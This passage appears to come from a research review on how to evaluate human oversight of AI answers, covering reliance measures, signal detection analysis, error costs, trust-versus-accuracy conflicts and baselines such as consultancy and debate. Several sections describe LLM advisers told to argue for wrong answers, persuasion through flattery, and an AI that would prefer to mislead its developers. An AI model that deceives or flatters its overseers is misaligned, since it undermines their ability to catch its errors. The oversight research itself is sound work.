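Relative AI reliance is how often a judge takes the AI's advice when the judge started out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a judge rejects the AI's advice when the judge started out right and the AI is wrong. A perfect judge would score 100% on both. Under A, relative AI reliance is 27/30 (90%) and relative self-reliance is 5/15 (33%). Under B, they are 17/30 (57%) and 13/15 (87%).

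The two-step design separates two kinds of failure under protocol A. Judges accepted 20 wrong answers, but the AI misled them in only 10 of those cases. In the other 10, they had already made the same mistake and the protocol failed to correct it. The two kinds may need different remedies, such as a warning about the AI for the first and better evidence about the question for the second.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four rows in which the judge's first answer matches the AI's. If the judge keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgement. If the judge abandons it after seeing the AI's matching answer, the researchers regard the result as collaboration rather than reliance.

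That exclusion makes sense for an AI that gives only a recommendation. It is less suitable for a debate or a critique, where one purpose of the arguments is to expose errors that the judge and the AI share. Protocol B's judges corrected four such errors, and neither measure counts these corrections. The same problem affects accuracy with initial disagreement, which *Knowing About Knowing* defines as accuracy on only the questions where the judge's first answer differed from the AI's. Protocol A scores 32/45 (71%) on this measure and B scores 30/45 (67%), although B's judges are right more often overall. Anyone testing a protocol that supplies arguments should report all eight counts.

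Schemmer and colleagues used both of their new measures in an experiment where 200 people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with advice from an AI. For half of them, the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

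Without the highlighting, relative self-reliance of 71.9% means that people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 28.1% of the time. They gave up a wrong answer for its correct one 29.6% of the time. This suggests that they were about equally likely to switch whether the AI was right or wrong, and that their self-reliance looks high because they rarely switched. With the highlighting, they switched 38.9% of the time when the AI was right and 30.5% when it was wrong, which is some evidence that they had begun to tell the difference.

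### How answering first changes the way judges use advice

People may be reluctant to give up an answer they have already committed to, so the two-step design can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's conclusions with each X-ray. Others recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after the conclusions appeared.

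The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's conclusions agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and seldom revised their diagnoses. They also found the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion, but they took no longer. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its conclusions at the start gained only slightly in accuracy because they also accepted more of its errors. The order made very little difference for findings that were critical or life-threatening for the animal. The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings, because the study had so few participants, all from one company.

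Other experiments have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier work in which answering first reduced over-reliance on wrong advice, but experts who answered first relied less on an AI that was more accurate than they were. Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues in which people who answered first followed the AI less and were less accurate. An earlier study by Fogliato with laypeople found no difference between the two orders.

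A larger body of data shows how firmly people hold on to their first answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. These figures alone don't show that committing to an answer made people resist the AI's, since they might also have distrusted the AI or been confident in their own view.

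A researcher can test whether asking for a first answer changes judges' final decisions by asking a random half of them for one and showing the other half the AI's answer straight away. If the two groups' final decisions are similar, the researcher can use the first answers with little concern. If they differ, the group that did not answer first gives the better estimate for workplaces where people will see the AI's output from the start, which Schoeffer and colleagues note is the case for many real decisions. Error detection and under-reliance can still be measured in that group, but relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can't, because they require a first answer.

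### Why accuracy depends on how often the AI is right

The AI in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was 86% accurate, but participants saw eight reviews it had classified correctly and eight it had got wrong, which gave the researchers enough errors to study. The participants' final accuracy, 54% without highlighting and 56% with it, was therefore measured with an AI that was right half the time. They would have scored differently on an ordinary sample of the AI's output.

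The calculation for two-choice questions is short. Let r be the share of questions that the AI gets right, h the share of its right answers that judges accept, and e the error-detection rate. Then

Accuracy = r × h + (1 − r) × e

Accuracy is therefore an average of h and e, weighted by how often the AI is right and wrong. For protocol A, h = 72/75 = 0.96 and e = 0.20. For protocol B, h = 62/75, or about 0.827, and e = 0.68. If the AI is right half the time, A's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 58%, and B's is 0.5 × 0.827 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 75%. The order reverses when the AI is very accurate:

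| AI is right | Accuracy under A | Accuracy under B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 75% |
| 75% | 77% | 79% |
| 95% | 92% | 82% |

To find where the two protocols are level, set their accuracies equal. On each wrong AI answer, B has an advantage of 0.68 − 0.20 = 0.48. On each right answer, A has an advantage of 0.96 − 0.827 = 0.133. The advantages cancel when

0.48 × (1 − r) = 0.133 × r

which gives r = 0.48 / 0.613, or about 78%. Below that, B's judges are right more often, and above it A's are. Two research teams could test the same protocols on judges who behave identically and reach opposite conclusions, only because one team chose questions that its AI found harder. At 95%, moreover, both protocols do worse than accepting every answer unchecked.

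The same reasoning applies to the alternative procedure that Berger and colleagues recommend based on their ten datasets. A person and the AI answer independently, and a second person breaks the tie when they disagree. Compared with giving one person the AI's advice, this raised accuracy by 10.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and lowered it by 11.9 points on questions it got wrong. Overall accuracy rose because the AI was right 77% of the time. On those figures, the tie-break would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time. It is also worse at catching the AI's errors at any level of AI accuracy, which the overall result does not show.

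If a study reports h and e separately, readers can estimate accuracy for their own system. The estimate assumes that judges would behave the same way with a better or worse AI, but they may not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly reliable systems and too little on unreliable ones. A very accurate AI's few mistakes may also be harder to spot than a weaker AI's. The estimate is safest when the new AI's accuracy is close to that of the AI in the experiment.

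### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

Protocol A's judges accept nearly everything, so they do better with a 95% accurate AI even if they are no better at recognising right answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, can measure the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from the tendency to accept answers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using it to study how people detect faulty AI output in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

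The theory assumes that each AI answer leaves the judge with some amount of evidence that it is right. Right answers produce more evidence on average than wrong ones, but the two overlap. The judge accepts an answer if the evidence exceeds a personal threshold. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′. The position of the threshold is called c, and it shows how readily the judge accepts. Researchers calculate both from the shares of right and wrong answers that judges accept:

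d′ = z(right answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(right answers accepted) + z(wrong answers accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative c means that the judge leans towards accepting and a positive c towards rejecting. (Some researchers count a detected error, not an accepted right answer, as the successful response. This reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ unchanged.)

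| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 96% | 83% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80% | 32% |
| d′ | 1.75 − 0.84 = 0.9 | 0.94 − (−0.47) = 1.4 |
| c | −1.3 | −0.2 |

Protocol B's judges are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but A's judges are much more willing to accept answers. If B's judges kept their d′ of 1.4 but became as willing to accept answers as A's, they would accept about 98% of right answers and detect 28% of errors. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would be correct in 94% of cases, compared with 92% for A's judges. A's lead at that level of AI accuracy therefore comes entirely from its judges' lower threshold for accepting answers. An organisation using B with a very accurate AI might combine B's better discrimination with A's willingness to accept by telling judges how rarely the AI errs.

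Judges can also have the wrong threshold for the AI they are checking. If all mistakes are equally bad, the threshold that gives the highest accuracy is

c = ln[(1 − r) / r] / d′

With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the best value for B's judges is about −0.8, which would make them 82% accurate. They lose nearly three percentage points by being too reluctant to accept, and their remaining errors come from limits on how well they can tell cases apart. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with the best that a rational person could achieve with the same information. It similarly separates the loss caused by following the AI too much or too little from the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart. Instructions and feedback may reduce the first kind of loss, while the second calls for better evidence or conditions. *Keeping an Eye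 on AI* (2026) lists poorly designed interfaces, too little time and lapses of attention among the things that stop people noticing relevant cues.

Two protocols can also have the same d′ and different thresholds. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme connected some of them. A simulated AI that was right 70% of the time recommended an answer to some participants. Others explored the evidence with its help but got no recommendation, and a control group worked alone. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present, and their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the control group's. The threshold of those who only explored the evidence did not differ significantly from the control group's.

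Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias and argue that an interface should not change people's thresholds. But they estimate the starting threshold at 1.16 in their statistical model, which is very cautious, so a lower one isn't necessarily worse. The shift matters because it changes which mistakes people make. An investigator who lowers the threshold for declaring a match will miss fewer culprits but accuse more innocent people. Each participant made only 20 decisions, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in d′.

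Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory to explain why people benefit less than they could from AI advice. They applied it only to cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. The low d′ means that people had trouble telling good advice from bad, and the positive c means that they were reluctant to take advice in general.

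That d′ isn't comparable with protocol A's 0.9, which covers every decision and so includes what the judges already knew. Judges who ignored the AI and answered 60% of questions correctly on their own would agree with 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.5. More than half of protocol A's score may therefore come from the judges' own knowledge rather than the protocol. Researchers who have the judges' first answers should also report the d′ those answers imply.

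The formula fails when judges accept all of the right answers or none of the wrong ones, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds half a case to each count of acceptances and one case to each total. The theory assumes that evidence varies equally for right and wrong answers and follows a normal curve, which researchers can't check from accept-or-reject verdicts alone. They should therefore publish the raw acceptance rates next to d′ and c.

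### When a missed error costs more than a false alarm

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. In practice, approving a wrong answer may do far more damage than rejecting a right one. A lawyer who wrongly rejects an AI's case summary loses an hour reading the case, while one who accepts a false summary may mislead a court. Let K be the cost of accepting a wrong answer, measured in wrongly rejected right answers. For each 100 answers,

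Total cost = K × wrong answers accepted + right answers rejected

Suppose a missed error is K times as bad as a false alarm. When the AI is right 75% of the time, the weighted error total is 20K + 3 under A and 8K + 13 under B, so B's total is lower whenever K is more than 10/12, or about 0.83. If K is 5, the totals are 103 under A and 53 under B, a much larger gap than you would expect from the two-point difference in accuracy.

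The AI's accuracy still matters. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, A's judges would accept 4 wrong answers in 100 and reject 3.8 right ones, while B's would accept 1.6 wrong answers and reject about 16.5 right ones. B now costs less only if a missed error is more than about 5.3 times as bad as a false alarm. In general, B is the better choice when

K > 0.28 × r / (1 − r)

where 0.28 is A's advantage on a right answer divided by B's advantage on a wrong one. Setting K to 1 recovers the 78% at which the two protocols are equally accurate.

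How sure a judge should be before accepting an answer also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the probability that an answer is right is p, accepting it has an expected loss of K × (1 − p) and rejecting it has an expected loss of p. Accepting is better when p is greater than K / (K + 1). A judge should accept above 50% when both mistakes are equally bad, but only above 83% when a missed error is five times as bad as rejecting a right answer. Researchers who collect well-calibrated probabilities can apply any such cut-off without rerunning the experiment.

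Judges who know the costs might therefore behave differently. In signal detection terms, the best threshold becomes c = ln[K × (1 − r) / r] / d′. With K at 5 and an AI that is right 75% of the time, A's judges could cut their cost from 103 to about 60 by becoming stricter, and B's could cut theirs from 53 to about 45. Most of the gap between the protocols would disappear, so researchers can mistake a difference in instructions for a difference in the help that judges received. Researchers should tell judges the costs and, if they pay for performance, make the payments proportional to those costs.

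Schoeffer and colleagues suggest another way to weight mistakes, the Fβ score used to evaluate machine-learning models. It combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. With β at 1, missed errors and false alarms count equally, and A scores 86.2% to B's 85.5%. With β at 0.5, a missed error counts four times as much as a false alarm, and B scores 87% to A's 81%. The score gives no direct credit for correctly rejecting a wrong answer, which is a drawback for oversight research and explains why A comes out ahead at β = 1 although B has the higher accuracy. A weighted total of the two kinds of mistake is easier to interpret, and readers can see its weights.

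Researchers seldom know K exactly, and choosing it after seeing the results would let them pick the winner. They can agree on a value beforehand with the people whom the mistakes will affect, or report the value at which the preferred protocol changes. In the example, they would report that B is preferable with a 75% accurate AI unless false alarms are worse than missed errors, and with a 95% accurate AI only if missed errors are more than five times as bad as false alarms. Elasky and colleagues argue that when judges' verdicts serve as training rewards, rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than withholding a reward from a right one. This implies that K is above 1, but not what its value is.

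## How often the measures point in different directions

In the invented example, protocol A scored better on confidence and agreement, while protocol B scored better on accuracy and error detection. Some real experiments on AI-assisted decisions have produced conflicts like this, but in others people's ratings of an AI have matched how they used it.

### What studies of AI advice measure

Raees and Papangelis counted how many of the 22 experiments in their review reported each measure:

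| Measure | Studies reporting it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate | 8 |
| Confidence in decisions | 8 |
| Mental demand | 5 |

At least five studies reported over-reliance without under-reliance, although some of them may have used relative AI reliance to capture cases where people wrongly rejected the AI's answers. In a study that measured neither under-reliance nor relative AI reliance, general suspicion of the AI could look like better judgement.

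The review selected studies that had an objective measure of appropriate reliance, so over-reliance is probably a less common outcome across the field than 13 in 22 suggests. Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and excluded, among others, experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. They see signs in their sample that objective measurement has become more common since earlier reviews, but selecting studies this way would have made that result more likely anyway.

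Vivian Lai and colleagues wrote one of those earlier reviews, which covered research up to 2021. They already separated behavioural measures of reliance from self-reported trust, and criticised the use of self-reports to measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis object that the review did not distinguish appropriate reliance from reliance in general. Some of the tools for making that distinction came later, including relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023.

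Of the 22 experiments, 20 also collected self-reports, so most had the data to check whether participants' ratings matched their decisions. The review classifies experiments by their measures and by whether their interventions worked, but not by whether the measures conflicted, so it doesn't report how often they did.

### Trusting one explanation and catching errors with another

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the clearest conflicts. People looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a stated share of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time recommended an answer. For half of the questions, it explained its answer with four photographs of meals it had classed as similar. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients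 it had recognised.

People recognised the AI's errors better with the example photographs, but they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. The same people used both, so the conflict can't be due to one group being more trusting or more skilled. In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. People could discover the mistake from the example photographs, but they had to compare the photographs with the meal themselves.

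In a separate experiment, 183 people who already knew the true fat content saw the same kinds of explanation and predicted what the AI would decide. They trusted and preferred the example photographs. The ranking by trust had reversed because the task was different. To learn how judges will feel about a protocol, researchers therefore have to ask people who have used it for the kind of decision it is meant to support.

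### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interfaces that push people to think before they accept an AI's suggestion. Participants saw a meal, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates to remove, and picked a replacement. Two simple designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. In three "cognitive forcing" designs, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it, depending on the design. Some participants had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people, who each tried two designs and answered 24 scored questions. The AI was wrong on six of them.

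| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice of ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

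When the AI was wrong, people were more than three times as likely to remove the correct ingredient with the forcing designs as with the simple ones, but their overall accuracy was about the same. Judging from the averages, accuracy on the questions the AI got right was roughly five percentage points lower with the forcing designs. People with no AI did best on the questions the AI got wrong, but they liked their system least. Their low ratings were consistent with overall accuracy, since having an AI helped on most questions, and conflicted only with the results on the questions the AI got wrong.

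Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who reported more trust and a stronger preference for the system performed worse when the AI was wrong. They conclude there is a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it reduces over-reliance. The comparison between designs is weaker evidence for this than the correlations are. Trust and preference were slightly lower for the forcing designs, but both differences could have been due to chance, and only the complexity ratings clearly differed.

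In this experiment, trust conflicted with accuracy but not with reliance on wrong advice. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove.

### When ratings follow behaviour

In other experiments, ratings and behaviour have mostly agreed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an LLM instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four discussions, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion.

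The third of their four experiments included the hardest test for the adviser. The fifth question was one that the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of participants in the conversation groups who gave up their correct answer:

| | Adviser previously helpful | Adviser previously unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
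| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much more on an adviser that had been right. Without feedback, the difference was between 38% and 48%, which could easily be due to chance. All of these figures are over-reliance rates, because the adviser was always wrong on the fifth question. People were most likely to follow this wrong advice when the adviser had a good record.

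People's later ratings mostly showed the same pattern as their decisions. In the first experiment, which provided feedback, the AI persuaded people in 95% of final discussions if it had been helpful, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had been unhelpful. People rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at an average of 4.1, 3.9 and 2.5 out of 7, respectively. In the fourth experiment, people rated LLM advisers as more reliable than human ones, and the LLMs were also more persuasive.

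Where ratings and decisions differed, the ratings were generally more sensitive to the adviser's quality. In the second experiment, without feedback, the AI persuaded people about 90% of the time, regardless of its record. But when people estimated how often the AI had been wrong, they gave the helpful AI 3.0 out of 7 and each of the other two 4.0. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been dimly aware of the AI's unreliability without acting on it.

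One reason for caution about this greater sensitivity is that persuasion rates near 90% left little room for an adviser's record to affect people's decisions. That doesn't apply to the third experiment, where people without feedback also rated unhelpful advisers as less persuasive and more deceptive but followed them no less often. In that experiment, though, people's estimates of how often the adviser had been wrong depended on its record only if they had received feedback. Each participant also gave several ratings but made only one final decision, so there were more chances to find a difference in the ratings. In the experiments with feedback, people learned the answer to the fifth question before giving their ratings, so they knew more about the adviser than when they made the decision.

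Even when ratings and reliance agree, neither has to match accuracy. Jones and colleagues recorded participants' confidence and accuracy on the final question before and after the discussion or, for some people in the third experiment, a one-line hint:

| Experiment | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1: questions people were unsure about | 21% → 76% | 51% → 47% |
| 3: questions they had confidently got right | 95% → 81% | 100% → 71% |
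| 4: questions they were confident about, right or wrong | 90% → 78% | 50% → 61% |

Confidence rose while accuracy fell slightly in the first experiment, both fell in the third, and confidence fell while accuracy rose in the fourth. A researcher who had recorded only confidence would have preferred the first set of discussions, even though they did not make people more accurate. Confidence was 76% for answers that were right 47% of the time. Zero on this scale means a pure guess, so 76% corresponds to a probability of about 88% of being right.

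The choice of questions explains part of these changes. Jones and colleagues picked questions on which people had been unusually unsure or unusually sure, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when people rate again. This can't explain the whole rise in the first experiment, because people's confidence ended up well above their average of about 65% across all questions.

### Two correlations that cannot both be right

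*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports results that at first appear to show trust and agreement moving in opposite directions. In the experiment, 208 people saw eight claims and an AI's verdict on each, and the AI was right about half of them. For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two pieces of evidence behind each verdict.

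Across all participants, trust and agreement had a correlation of +0.43, so people who trusted the AI more tended to use its verdicts more often. But Warren and colleagues report negative correlations within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Combining groups can reverse a correlation in this way only if the groups have very different averages, for example if one group has both much higher trust and much higher agreement than the others.

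These groups had nearly the same average trust (33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50) and average agreement (52%, 58% and 54%). The published test statistics imply that group membership accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust and less than 2% of the variation in agreement. Differences between groups could therefore add at most about 0.01 to the overall correlation, which is the square root of the product of those two shares. If the correlations within the groups were right, the overall correlation would be close to −0.3.

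The three negative correlations average −0.29, exactly the overall correlation that Warren and colleagues report between trust and use of the *evidence*. They most likely printed the figures for evidence use by mistake. If they had instead reversed the coding of agreement within the groups, the average should have been about −0.43. Only the raw data could confirm which correlation is right, but the positive one is more plausible. It also fits participants' comments, such as "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

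The study therefore gives no good evidence that trust and agreement conflicted, and probably shows that they went together. The trust scores came from statements about the AI's competence, honesty and good intentions, and about willingness to depend on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, labels the same scores "subjective reliance", which could easily lead readers who see only that label to think the scores measure behaviour rather than attitude.

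Usefulness ratings and the ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones did diverge in the experiment. People who saw an explanation of the AI's verdict rated it 5.12 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.70 among people who saw only a restatement of the verdict. But the explanation group was no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 1.0 in both groups. They used 76% of the AI's right verdicts and 39% of its wrong ones, compared with 73% and 36% in the restatement group.

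### The pattern by type of study

None of these sources can establish how often the measures diverge overall. A meaningful rate would require a representative set of studies and a fixed definition of conflict. The definition would have to specify, for instance, whether two measures conflict when one changes and the other stays the same, or only when they favour different protocols. Surprising conflicts may also be easier to publish than agreement.

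The available experiments suggest that conflicts are more likely when researchers compare several ways of presenting the same AI. The AI's quality is constant, so any difference in trust must come from the presentation or from chance. Both experiments on food made this kind of comparison, as did Warren and colleagues when they collected usefulness ratings. Buçinca and colleagues cite a more extreme case from Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, who showed people misleading or truthful explanations of one biased model. People were almost ten times as likely to trust the model when the explanations hid its bias.

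Some studies instead vary the quality of the AI, so there is a real difference for ratings to reflect. Jones and colleagues found that people's ratings and reliance both reflected an AI adviser's track record when they received feedback. Without feedback, their ratings only partly reflected it and their reliance did not.

Studies have also found conflicts between how people rate themselves and how they perform. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people who were more confident in their performance tended to perform worse. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate and more confident on its questions at the start, but no better at resisting the adviser.

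A typical oversight experiment gives judges the same AI answers under different protocols, so it is a comparison of presentation. This creates a particular risk that ratings will favour a protocol that doesn't help judges.

### Why the measures diverge

People may judge an explanation by how easy or impressive it is to read. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) argue that people seldom analyse each explanation and tend instead to form a general view of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, some participants found evidence more credible when it contained statistics, although they couldn't see where it came from. Jones and colleagues found that an LLM was more likely to persuade people if it flattered them, even in its first message. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. Such features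 can raise trust and confidence whether an answer is right or wrong.

People may take difficulty as a sign that something is going badly. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues in which students preferred passive teaching and thought they learned more from it, but learned more from demanding, active lessons. In the carbohydrate task, people who found the work harder were better at identifying the correct ingredient when the AI was wrong, and worse when it was right. A high rating for mental demand may mean that judges are checking carefully or that they are struggling, and the researcher needs accuracy data to know which.

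Without feedback, people have little chance to correct a mistaken impression. Jones and colleagues found that people could sometimes resist a false claim without becoming more sceptical of the AI that made it. In the early discussions of their third experiment, people without feedback who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. By the final discussion, those who had heard four false arguments were no less willing to follow the AI. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

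The relationship between trust and accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that, on two-choice questions, judges who report one more point of trust accept 10 percentage points more of the AI's right answers and 10 points more of its wrong ones. They will be 5 points more accurate if the AI is right 75% of the time, no more accurate if it is right half the time, and 10 points less accurate on the questions it gets wrong. The negative correlation in the carbohydrate task came from questions the AI got wrong, so it doesn't show that people who trusted the AI more did worse overall.

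Trust and accuracy can also be negatively correlated across judges even when a new protocol raises both. Suppose that half of the judges enjoy hard thinking. Under the old protocol, they rate their trust at 3 out of 5 and are right 80% of the time, while the others rate it at 4 and are right 60% of the time. The new protocol raises everyone's trust by half a point and everyone's accuracy by five percentage points, but within each protocol the more trusting judges are still less accurate. To choose between protocols, a researcher should compare the average results of randomly assigned groups, because a correlation across people can reflect differences between the people rather than the effect of the protocol.

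Averages can also hide differences between people. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants in the carbohydrate task by how much they said they enjoyed demanding thinking. Among those who enjoyed it more, average trust was 3.89 with the simple designs and 3.56 with the forcing designs. Among the others, it was 3.93 with both. Although average trust in this second group was the same, their performance when the AI was wrong improved with the forcing designs, as the share of correct ingredients removed rose from 9% to 26%.

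## Choosing what to compare a protocol with

Whether a protocol looks successful depends on what the researcher compares it with. In the invented example, judges working alone were right on 60% of questions, and they reached 77% under protocol A and 79% under B. But simply deferring to the AI would have raised them to 75%, which is most of the gain under either protocol.

### What each comparison can prove

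| Comparison | What beating it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The AI and the protocol together help the judge | Whether the judge checked anything or copied a better-informed AI |
| AI alone (deference) | The judge adds something to the AI's answers | Whether the judge caught errors by checking or already knew the answers |
| Judge with ordinary access to the AI | The protocol helps more than normal use of the AI | Whether either one beats deference |
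| Consultancy | The protocol helps more than one adviser who is wrong half the time | How judges treat an AI that they know is usually right |
| Open consultancy | The protocol helps more than one adviser who defends its own answer | Whether it would also beat an adviser trained to persuade |
| Judge with equal time or web search | The AI's help is worth more than the time it takes | How judges do when a search turns up nothing useful |

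Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give the case for comparing a protocol with the judge alone. Where law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide, the AI can't be used alone, so what matters is whether its help improves the person's decisions. This comparison also reveals protocols that make judges worse. But doing better than the judge alone is weak evidence of oversight, because a judge who copies a better-informed AI will also do better.

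Testing the AI alone takes almost no work, since the researcher only has to compare its answers with the answer key. If a protocol is less accurate than the AI alone, an organisation that cares only about accuracy would do better without the judge. An organisation that also cares about catching errors might still do better with the judge, because deferring to the AI catches none. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, protocol B is less accurate than deference but still the better choice if missing an error is more than about 4.8 times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

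Researchers can test whether a protocol's structure matters by comparing the protocol with ordinary access to the AI. If judges do no better with a debate than with a normal chat with the same model, an organisation has no reason to pay for the debate.

A judge who spends fifteen minutes reading a debate has also had fifteen minutes to think about the question. Giving the comparison group the same time, with or without a search engine, separates the effect of the debate from the effect of the extra time. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues had ten people answer the questions with web search and no AI. These ten were right 73% of the time, about the same as larger groups who also saw the AI's answer. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but without such a group, researchers could easily credit the AI with improvements that came from the search engine.

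Kenton and colleagues added an upper limit. They tested an AI judge that could read the whole text the questions were about, as well as judges that saw only what the debaters quoted from it. Readers can then see how much of the possible improvement a protocol delivers.

### Why consultancy makes deference fail

In consultancy, the AI is assigned a wrong answer half the time. A judge who accepts everything is therefore right only 50% of the time, and any accuracy above that must come from telling good advice from bad or from what the judge already knew. This rule also produces many errors to study. In 200 sessions, judges face 100 wrong answers, compared with 50 from an AI that is right 75% of the time and 10 from one that is right 95% of the time.

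One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments defended the rule in a comment on Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024). If the AI is 90% accurate, a judge who always defers to it will be right 90% of the time, which leaves little room for protocols to differ. Starting every protocol from even odds makes it easier to see how much useful information judges get from each. The researcher did not propose using an adviser with even odds of being right to answer real questions.

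The drawback is that the adviser doesn't resemble an AI that people know is usually right. Judges who expect half of the advice to be false have good reason to doubt all of it. With a good AI, judges may stop expecting mistakes, and Recchia and colleagues point out that consultancy can't test for this danger directly.

Errors in consultancy also differ in kind from errors in ordinary use. A model told to defend a wrong answer would often have given the right one if asked directly, and its training in truthfulness may make it argue the false side badly. When a model is wrong without being told to be, its argument may contain fewer signs of the error. Judges could therefore be better at catching errors in consultancy. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy across their tasks, but they say consultancy was probably a weak baseline because the adviser was wrong half the time.

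### Letting the adviser choose its answer

Open consultancy gives judges an adviser that is usually right, which is the realistic situation. As of March 2026, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy. Researchers should also report the AI's own accuracy, because judges in open consultancy sometimes reject right answers. A protocol can therefore beat open consultancy and still be less accurate than simply accepting the AI's answers.

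Roger's original version includes training in which the adviser picks a side and defends it. A non-expert then estimates the probability that this side is correct, and the adviser receives that probability as its reward. After training, developers ask the adviser which side it would defend and take that as the answer, without anyone judging its arguments.

This works if the adviser can make the correct answer more convincing than the wrong one. An adviser that knows how convincing it can make each answer, and wants the highest reward, will then pick the correct one. According to Roger, this holds even for an AI that would rather mislead its developers, because training penalises it for choosing the less convincing side.

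Roger also describes an artificial case in which open consultancy beats debate. In this case, the correct side is slightly more convincing on average, but judges' reactions vary widely and unpredictably from one argument to the next. A debate judge, who compares two arguments, therefore picks the correct side only slightly more than half the time. In open consultancy, the trained adviser can't predict the variation, so it does best by always choosing the side that is more convincing on average, which is the correct one.

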